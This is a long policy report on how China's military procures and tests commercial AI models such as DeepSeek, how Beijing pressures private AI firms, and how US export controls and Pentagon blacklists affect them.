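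In a notice of 10 July, the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training network where people practise attack and defence, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but the request is technically plausible. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

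According to IANS, the committees found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees inferred with "moderate confidence" that the unit and the company had a channel, but did not report what anyone discussed. The unit would not need a meeting to obtain the weights of Z.ai's models, since the company publishes them. It might want help adapting or running a model, or the visits might have had another purpose. The committees attached a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

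Chinese military researchers have also used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). Counts of PLA contracts don't include this kind of use, which can happen without the companies' agreement.

### From a tender to a working system

A tender is evidence that somebody in the PLA wanted a product and had permission to look for one. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone supplied them. An award notice is stronger evidence of a purchase, because the buyer has chosen a supplier and usually agreed a price, but the supplier can still deliver late or deliver something that nobody uses.

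Beihang University has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target small, low-flying aircraft. Reuters cautions that a patent does not necessarily indicate working technology.

Research results need similar care. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-powered system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify the claim. The claimed speed is more than 200 scenarios a second, so an ordinary simulation program probably did most of the calculation, with DeepSeek setting up the problem or interpreting the results. Faster calculation also does not ensure that planners have judged the enemy's forces and intentions correctly, which is often the hard part of military planning.

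In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a prototype military vehicle powered by DeepSeek that was supposed to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Party officials promoted it as an early sign of what China could do with AI. The company did not answer questions about it, and a vehicle that performs well at a launch can still fail on rough ground or when an enemy jams its signals. The same caution applies to the unmanned vehicles and aircraft that the PLA showed at its parade in September 2025.

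A fielded system is one that units have received and use. The clearest example from a private supplier is Tengden's TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. McFaul and colleagues report that the PLA Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, and describe it as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state arms industry selling the PLA a complete military system. This is good evidence that a newer company can supply operational units, but because the product is an aircraft, its use is weak evidence of how far the PLA relies on general models.

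There is weaker evidence that the PLA uses training software. Magicode, a Beijing company with three contracts, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its virtual combat platforms for training and wargames. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* cites a Foreign Affairs article by the Georgetown researchers, which says officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. A mistake in a simulation does little harm, so it would make sense for the PLA to adopt AI there before using it in weapons.

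### Doubts within the PLA

Some Chinese military researchers are enthusiastic about DeepSeek. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology claimed that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models. Other researchers said it was about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and argued that it could therefore run on drones. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons depend on outside estimates. Even a model an eighth the size of GPT-4 would need far more memory than a small drone carries.

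The Jamestown Foundation also found several doubters. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They preferred V3 for such work, but warned that it was worse at reasoning and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The preference is puzzling because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two full models are the same size. Either the researchers had a smaller version in mind or they did not know the models well.

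Their worry about bad advice is more serious. Evaluations from defence research institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on an unreliable network, and that the tests used too few examples for strong statistical confidence. These are serious problems for a system that has to work while an enemy attacks its communications. A model that sometimes responds too slowly or picks the wrong target may be worse than a simpler program that fails in predictable ways.

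Other PLA authors worry about security, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an enemy can study the same model to look for inputs that mislead it. Officers may also find it hard to explain why a model recommended a strike, or to decide who is responsible if it was wrong. Some supporters of wider use accept these objections and propose technical safeguards and continued human control.

These doubts apply to the models of 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Better models could fix some of the bad advice, but jamming and small test samples would remain problems. The PLA also has less recent combat experience than the US military, so it may take longer to discover which systems fail in battle.

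The procurement is worth taking seriously whether or not any one model is ready, because a unit that tries ten cheap tools and keeps two has still gained something. According to The Decoder's summary, the Georgetown researchers argue that China is experimenting with whatever is available and betting that small gains will add up. Probasco and colleagues add that the US lead in advanced models does not guarantee that its military will adopt AI faster.

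The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after a trial. In the award notices, 78% of the winners appear only once in two years, whereas one might expect the same small firms to win again if the PLA regularly turned successful trials into larger orders. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because two years is a short time and a successful supplier may move on to invitation-only contracts that the PLA does not publish. Larger repeat orders or reports of units using a named system in exercises would be much better evidence.

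For now, the PLA probably uses general models more for office and research work than in weapons. In May 2025 a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The PLA's request for GLM was for an office network. China's police also use DeepSeek, mostly to draft documents and for other basic tasks, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A military that uses general models this way gets a real but modest benefit, much as a civilian ministry would.

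## How does the Chinese state control private AI firms, and where does its control stop?

The private companies in the procurement records seem to have sold to the PLA because it paid them. It is harder to tell whether they could have refused. The Chinese state has many ways to put pressure on a company it does not own, but it designed most of them for censorship, counter-espionage or financial regulation. Some would do little to help an officer get a reluctant developer to build something.

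### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Foreign governments usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 as evidence of state control over private firms. Under Article 7, as translated in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". China's 2014 counter-espionage law mainly obliged people to stop foreign spies. Tanner sees the 2017 law as a move from defence to offence because it obliges people to help China gather intelligence itself.

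Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) includes military intelligence among the agencies with these powers. A PLA intelligence unit could therefore presumably demand a developer's user records or an engineer's help in adapting a model. An artillery unit that wanted targeting software would have a weaker claim, because buying weapons is not ordinarily intelligence work. But the law leaves "intelligence" undefined and ties it to almost every national interest, so an ambitious official could interpret the term more broadly.

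Much of the argument over how far this duty goes concerns the telecoms maker Huawei. Its Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, concluded that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand hidden access to Huawei's equipment. The London firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. In the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, outside experts noted that nobody had tested the law on this point. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy party secretary.

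The wording of the National Intelligence Law gives Huawei's lawyers some support. Companies have to help only "according to law", Article 8 requires the agencies to respect lawful rights, and Article 27 lets a company report officials who exceed their powers. Someone who obstructs intelligence work without committing a crime faces at most 15 days' detention. Legislators also deleted "enterprises" from the draft's list of those who must help, although the law still covers organisations, which presumably include companies.

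Tanner found no right to refuse a demand and no procedure for suspending an improper one. A company might have to complain to the same agency that made the demand. The 2014 counter-espionage law also bars people from refusing to give evidence in espionage investigations, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, and The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* argues that the duty to help applies to Chinese companies abroad. The wording does not create an unlimited duty, but a company has no independent body to hear a dispute over its limits.

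Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the wording matters little. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he reviewed both firms' work and objected that it assumes independent courts. He sees Chinese courts as an arm of the state that cannot protect a company from it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) likewise argues that the party follows the law when that helps it and ignores the law when it gets in the way.

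If Clarke is right, the 2017 law also matters less than many of its critics suppose, because officials could demand help before it existed. Its practical effect may be on routine requests, where a junior official can now cite the law instead of asking a superior for backing, and a company's lawyer knows that demanding a warrant will probably achieve little.

### Data, mobilisation and registration

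The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for a national-security or criminal investigation. For an AI developer, that data could include customers' prompts and uploaded documents. The law gives the state access to data a company already holds but does not oblige the company to build anything new.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further on paper. Once the national legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities, presumably including data centres, but must pay compensation. China has not ordered a national mobilisation under this law, so nobody knows how officials would apply it to a model's weights or to the engineers who maintain them.

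Developers deal with model registration far more often. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register the service. The main technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including politically sensitive ones, and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had registered 302 services. The regulator can keep a product out of the domestic consumer market, which is a serious threat to any large developer. But the rules mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public, and they exempt models that a company uses only internally.

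Companies had some success in softening these rules. The first draft, from April 2023, would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final version required developers to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted research not offered as a service to the public.

### Party cells, golden shares and state money

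The party requires a cell in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to provide what the cell needs for its activities. By the party's count, 73% of private companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's party committee has no comparable legal power, and its influence depends on who sits on it and how closely the founder thinks higher officials are watching.

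ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shows how officials can create that influence. In April 2018 regulators shut down its popular joke-sharing app for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, promised to strengthen party work in the company, and said he would expand the team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Zhang offered the company's party committee this larger role under pressure from regulators, not from the committee itself.

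Golden shares give the state a formal seat on some company boards. In 2021, a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar 1% stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, came with a board seat and a veto over some content and financing decisions. Both subsidiaries held licences for media businesses, so the state probably wanted these shares to control what people see online. A state-appointed director could raise military work at a board meeting, but one vote in three is not enough to decide on a contract, and a company can put that work in a different subsidiary.

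The Chinese state uses funds and subsidies to attract AI firms. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing power. In March 2025 Z.ai took money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. An investor can require a company to move an office or use local chips in return for its money. A company can bargain if three cities are competing for it, but not if it is a start-up with only one state backer.

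### How Beijing stopped Ant Group and then made peace

In November 2020 Chinese authorities stopped what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, two days before it was due. Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, had planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong. On 24 October its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two executives, and officials published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

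The regulators had a reasonable case, because Ant kept on its own books only about 2% of the loans it arranged and would have lost little if borrowers defaulted. But they had known about this for years, and the timing made the speech look decisive. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platforms, and the central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company under its supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. A final fine of about 7 billion yuan that July largely ended the campaign.

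By then China's economy was weak, and its leaders wanted private companies to invest again. On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium for business leaders in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also attended. Xi told them their difficulties were temporary and it was time for private companies to show what they could do. A law promising private firms fair competition and protection from arbitrary fines took effect that May.

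Ant is the clearest case of the state's power to punish a private company. Ma lost control of the company, and no court could have saved the listing. But the state did not nationalise Ant or run it, and after about two and a half years it wanted to regain the confidence of the same businessmen. Founders probably learned more from the campaign about avoiding public quarrels with officials than about what to build.

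### Manus and the limits of leaving

The company behind Manus tried to leave China. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications, and it runs on other developers' models. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* traces its early development to engineers at a Beijing company set up in 2022. The founders added a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. That spring the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. By mid-2025 the headquarters and most of the China-based staff had moved to Singapore, and on 29 December Meta announced that it was buying the business, reportedly for $2 billion or a little more.

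Beijing had let Manus and its staff leave China, but it objected to Meta buying the company. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. In March the authorities stopped two co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The announcement was one line long, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

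Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but the Chambers analysis reconstructs how Chinese law could still apply to the sale. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the agency banned the acquisition of the Manus "project", which is a vaguer term than shares in a Singapore company. A project that began in Beijing could count as Chinese even after it moved. The law allows no appeal, but a company can consult officials, change the deal or accept conditions during the review. The ban may therefore have followed failed bargaining, although the decision does not show whether anyone bargained.

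The Chinese agency had no authority in Singapore or California. The order was probably effective because the founders were Chinese citizens, two of whom could not leave China, and because some of the investors did most of their business there. Meta also stood to lose revenue from Chinese companies, which spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its platforms.

Manus and Meta complied, separating their operations and ending data sharing in May, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. The founders and three existing investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, bought the shares back at the $2 billion valuation. Regulators kept new investors out of the buyback because they wanted a strict return to the position before Meta's purchase. But Tencent took over Benchmark's stake, so the largest outside shareholder changed from an American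 firm to a Chinese one.

In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). It was still in Singapore, with its founders in charge, when it resumed independent operations in September. Reuters' *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026) reported in October that the Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital had led a new funding round, and earlier press reports had put the valuation at $4 billion. The two co-founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore, so any travel ban had ended or allowed exceptions. Manus was hiring teams to make products for the Chinese market, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

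A Chinese-founded developer can move abroad and prosper, but moving did not free Manus from Beijing's control when it wanted to sell itself to an American rival. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes China's ban on the sale as probably the first of its kind in AI that the country has made public. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, said the ban does not stop AI companies from going abroad. Founders may still conclude that they should leave earlier, before they have a Beijing company or Chinese investors for the state to pressure.

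### Keeping the engineers at home

Officials have since tightened restrictions on foreign travel by AI staff. In May 2026 agencies began requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported in September that the requirement now extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many employees the curbs affect.

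The published rules are firmer evidence. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to bar people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". China also has a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app. The list does not cover all AI. Its entry on speech and AI interfaces applies only to technology designed for Chinese and minority languages, according to the Chambers analysis.

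These measures can stop an engineer from leaving the country and a company from coming under foreign ownership, but they cannot make the engineer work well on a military project. They also give ambitious people a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

### What is known about DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded, and relied on the fund's money in its early years. That gave it more independence than a start-up with state investors. Liang nevertheless attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the meeting with Xi four weeks later. State television showed him at both. The meetings prove that he had official favour and access. They do not show that he agreed to anything, and a founder could hardly decline such an invitation.

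According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the laws described above apply. The PLA contracts that the Jamestown Foundation described went to other companies, so they do not show that DeepSeek itself works for the military.

The State Department official who accused DeepSeek of willingly helping the military also told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had given technology services to PLA research institutions, shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus, and used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US chip controls. The official counted more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers but released no evidence that DeepSeek was a party to the contracts. Like the tenders, these mentions show only that the military wants the models.

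That April, the House Select Committee on China had argued that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to the Chinese state. Its evidence included a finding by the security company Feroot that DeepSeek's web login page contained code connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator. Researchers who tested the page in North America did not see it send data to China Mobile, but they could not rule it out.

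The allegations may be true, since US agencies have unpublished intelligence. On the public record, the state favours DeepSeek and could compel it, but the only evidence that the company has willingly served the military is an official's claim.

### Where companies still get their way

The PLA relies on tenders, subsidies and a military-civil fusion commission to attract private firms, which suggests that the state cannot direct them at will. The choice of chips is a more recent test of state control, because Beijing wants developers to use Chinese processors, while developers want the ones that train models best.

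After DeepSeek released R1, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. A month later, according to the same newspaper, the internet regulator told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The order implies that the companies had not followed earlier advice to buy Chinese chips.

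Chinese makers held 41% of the domestic market for AI processors by May 2026, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Foreign suppliers still had more than half, despite US export controls and years of pressure from Beijing. The state can block chip purchases at customs, but it cannot make Huawei's chips as good as Nvidia's for training models. If it wants strong domestic models, it has to let developers buy some of the foreign chips they ask for.

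Local governments complicate control further, because officials need growth in their own province to win promotion and compete for the same companies. At a meeting on urban policy in July 2025, Xi questioned whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A mayor who has put public money into a developer has a reason to protect it from another agency's demands, especially if a rival city would welcome the company.

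Open-weight release is weaker evidence of independence, since the companies' interests and the state's mostly coincide. Companies publish weights largely for commercial reasons, because foreign developers who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own machines. Beijing gains influence abroad and a free supply of models for its ministries. A developer's independence would be better tested if Beijing told it to keep its best model private. Beijing could probably stop the next release, but not recall weights that had already been published.

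The state can usually force a single company to comply if senior leaders decide to. Doing so takes up their attention and frightens investors, and it works better for stopping a company from doing something than for making it build something. A developer that sells nothing to the PLA is unlikely to face this pressure as long as the PLA can get models elsewhere.

### Have Chinese AI workers protested?

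Chinese AI workers are not known to have protested publicly against military work, as employees at American companies have. Chinese technology workers have protested about other things. In March 2019 programmers used GitHub, an American-owned code-sharing site, to campaign against working from 9am to 9pm six days a week. More than 200,000 users endorsed the page, and several Chinese companies soon blocked it in their web browsers. In 2021 China's supreme court declared such hours illegal.

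Opposing military work would be riskier than complaining about overtime. Military projects involve state secrets, independent unions are illegal, and censors can remove a petition before most colleagues see it. Many engineers may not know that the PLA uses their model, because another company installed it.

The lack of reported protests in China is poor evidence that workers agree with military projects, because secrecy and censorship may hide protests from outsiders. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one such protest has happened. If outsiders would miss nine protests out of ten, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to about 47%. If they would miss only one in ten, as might be true in the United States, hearing of none should lower it to about 9%. These rates are only illustrative.

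It is equally weak evidence of hidden dissent. Some engineers surely support their country's armed forces, and others may avoid the issue by taking a civilian job. Interviews with former employees would be more informative, but engineers who need permission to travel, or whose families do, have good reason to decline.

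## Do US restrictions on Chinese firms tied to the military work?

US restrictions have probably slowed Chinese AI development, but there is little sign that they keep AI from the PLA. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas the PLA can run a free model on a handful of them.

Older export controls depended largely on what the buyer meant to do with a product. US officials came to think that military-civil fusion made a Chinese buyer's assurances worthless, because a civilian company might pass the product to the PLA by choice or under orders. In 2020 the Commerce Department abolished an exception that had let civilian buyers in China import some sensitive goods without a licence. The Pentagon published its first list of Chinese military companies the same year. In January 2021 Congress passed Section 1260H of that year's defence act, the law behind the present list.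 It created a category, "military-civil fusion contributor", that can include companies that sell nothing to the PLA.

The chip controls of October 2022 went further and covered all of China. Their stated purpose was to hold back China's military modernisation, but they apply whether or not the buyer has military ties. A year later Commerce extended them to weaker chips and more chipmaking equipment. It also added 13 companies to its Entity List for their work on AI and chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

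### How the five main tools differ

| Tool | Test | Effect | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Specific facts suggest that a firm acts, or may act, against US security or foreign-policy interests | Suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled goods, software or technology | Petition to a committee of agencies, which must agree unanimously |
| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | Ties to the Chinese military or certain state bodies, or "fusion contributor" status, plus commercial activity and some US operations | No Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, no Pentagon purchases of its products through others | Annual review, petition or lawsuit |
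| Chip controls (Commerce) | The chip's performance, and whether the buyer or its parent company is Chinese | Refusal for the best chips, case-by-case licences for some older ones | A licence or a weaker chip |
| Outbound-investment rules (Treasury) | The Chinese firm develops AI for military use, or any model above a computing threshold | Americans may not invest, and must report some smaller cases | An exemption in the national interest |
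| Visa proclamation of 2020 (State Department) | A graduate student or researcher has ties to an institution that supports MCF | No student or exchange visa | An individual waiver |

The Entity List usually does the most direct damage because it cuts a company off from American suppliers. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, when the US Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military. A separate Military End-User List covers companies whose activities support military uses, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

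Both lists identify companies by name, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule to cover any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule two months later, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare-earth exports. Even if the rule were in force, the founder of a listed firm could presumably avoid it by opening a new company in his own name, because the rule depends on ownership and not control, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out.

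The Section 1260H list bars the companies on it from selling to the Pentagon, which few Chinese companies did anyway. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expected the contracting ban, which began on 30 June 2026, to have little immediate impact. The public label harms companies more than the ban does. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that a listed company is also more likely to be added to a Treasury list that restricts American investors. Supporters value the list's effect as a warning, and FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) called the June update a warning shot at Beijing and Wall Street.

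The Pentagon can put a company on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies only if the company operates in the United States, at least indirectly. In June it removed ten companies because they had no such operations, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A Chengdu software firm that sells only to the PLA would therefore probably not be listed.

Treasury's investment rules took effect in January 2025. Their main computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so any Chinese company training a model near the current frontier would exceed it. The visa proclamation is the loosest of the five tools, because the State Department has not published a list of the institutions it covers and it can apply to students whose own research has no military use.

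### The case against Alibaba, Baidu and BYD

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list grew from 134 companies in 2025 to 188 in June 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon had posted a very similar version in February but withdrew it within minutes. Asia Times attributes the withdrawal to Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Beijing.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's public reasons in two sentences per company. It describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the agency that owns the big state-owned enterprises, and as a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Baidu's entry is the same apart from the name. BYD's adds that the company is in, or affiliated with, a military-civil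 fusion zone, and none of the three entries mentions the PLA.

More specific evidence exists outside the Pentagon's public notice. The White House memo described earlier also alleged that Alibaba employees told the PLA about software flaws that nobody had yet patched. Asia Times cites a 2019 report by the research firm Radarlock, which said BYD shared equipment with the state arms conglomerates Norinco and AVIC and had developed batteries with a defence research institute. The Pentagon may have relied on such material in secret, but the notice does not cite it.

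All three companies rejected the label. Baidu said it would use every option to get off the list, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*. Alibaba sued on 23 June. Its petition, quoted in AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), denied any relationship with SASAC. It also argued that being regulated by the ministry does not make Alibaba an affiliate, since every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry.

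That is a strong objection. If regulation by the ministry is enough to make a company a military-civil fusion contributor, an internet company could refuse all military work and still qualify for the list, which would therefore give it no reason to refuse.

Alibaba has been less consistent about whether being listed harms it. In November 2025 it said that a listing "would not affect our ability to conduct business as usual", according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as 'no basis'* (2025). Seven months later it told the court that it was losing American backers.

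### What the courts have decided

US law barred the Pentagon from hiring contractors that share lobbyists with a listed company, and Alibaba had parted with dozens of lobbyists in Washington. On 26 October a federal judge in California ordered the government not to apply that rule to Alibaba's lobbyists for now, but Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* notes that the company stays on the list. The court wants to see the Pentagon's evidence before it rules on the listing, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). Two BYD subsidiaries also sued over the lobbying rule in September.

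The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec, which the Pentagon listed on the same day as Alibaba, did better. The Pentagon had cited a 5.32% stake as evidence of state ownership. That figure was actually the share of a state aviation fund's portfolio invested in WuXi stock, and the fund owned only about 0.001% of the company, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026). On 7 August Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing, which he compared to a scarlet letter, NDTV's *US Court Bars Pentagon From Adding WuXi AppTec To China Military List* reported. The Pentagon had removed WuXi by 9 November but may list it again if it explains its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

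The drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai won less from the federal appeals court in Washington. On 14 August the court found that the Pentagon had given no public reason for one of its two claims against DJI, because it had blacked out all but the heading of that section of its report. But the court upheld the other claim, that DJI knowingly received state help through its status as a national technology centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, that status brings subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan ($700,000 to $2 million) and tax breaks. Many Chinese technology companies receive such subsidies, so the Pentagon could probably use the same argument against a large number of them.

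Four days later the court ruled that the Pentagon had denied Hesai due process, but it left the listing in effect, as Clough reported in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says* (2026). According to Hesai, the Pentagon must now show the company its unclassified evidence and let it reply.

These rulings mostly concern whether the Pentagon explained its decisions and followed a fair procedure. They do not establish that WuXi or Hesai has no military ties, or that DJI, which failed to get off the list, supplies the PLA. Still, companies that sue get off the list fairly often. Before WuXi, the phone maker Xiaomi and the chip-equipment maker AMEC were also removed after suing.

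### Do American chips reach the PLA?

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, two of the Georgetown researchers behind the procurement studies, argued for stricter chip controls. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes two ways American computing power helps the PLA.

The PLA benefits indirectly from American-designed chips through commercial models. Companies such as DeepSeek train their models on these chips, and the PLA then asks suppliers to install the models. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, and analyze flight paths and images.

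The PLA also tries to get the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B in electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The United States had barred the export of H100s to China in 2022. Another unit wanted to rent supercomputer time and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

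Nvidia argues that the PLA does not depend on American chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", according to Taiwan News (2025). Jensen Huang, the company's longtime leader, argued that the PLA could not rely on American chips because of the security risk.

The procurement records partly support Nvidia's argument. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the PLA uses American chips and that many of the documents require domestic technology. A procurement request also does not prove that anything was delivered. But Rizzo's statement addresses only the chips that the PLA itself uses. Even if the PLA had only Huawei processors, it could still benefit from models that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips.

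The request for sixteen H100s also shows a limit of chip controls. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of Meta's open-weight Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. If so, the laboratory wanted a model that an American company had largely built and released for free.

### How many H200s has China received?

The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can legally buy from the United States, and it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export it case by case, instead of presuming they would be refused. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia sells to American customers, buyers must screen their own customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test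 the chips, and a 25% tariff applies when they pass through the country. The more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted companies to use domestic chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

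Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. It has not said how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the total would be 80,000 to 96,000, or roughly 10,000 each for ten buyers.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. A Georgetown researcher said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that the halt may not change much, since China had already refused most deliveries. As of early December, US rules still allow licensed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is not making any.

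### Denying chips to the PLA and slowing Chinese AI

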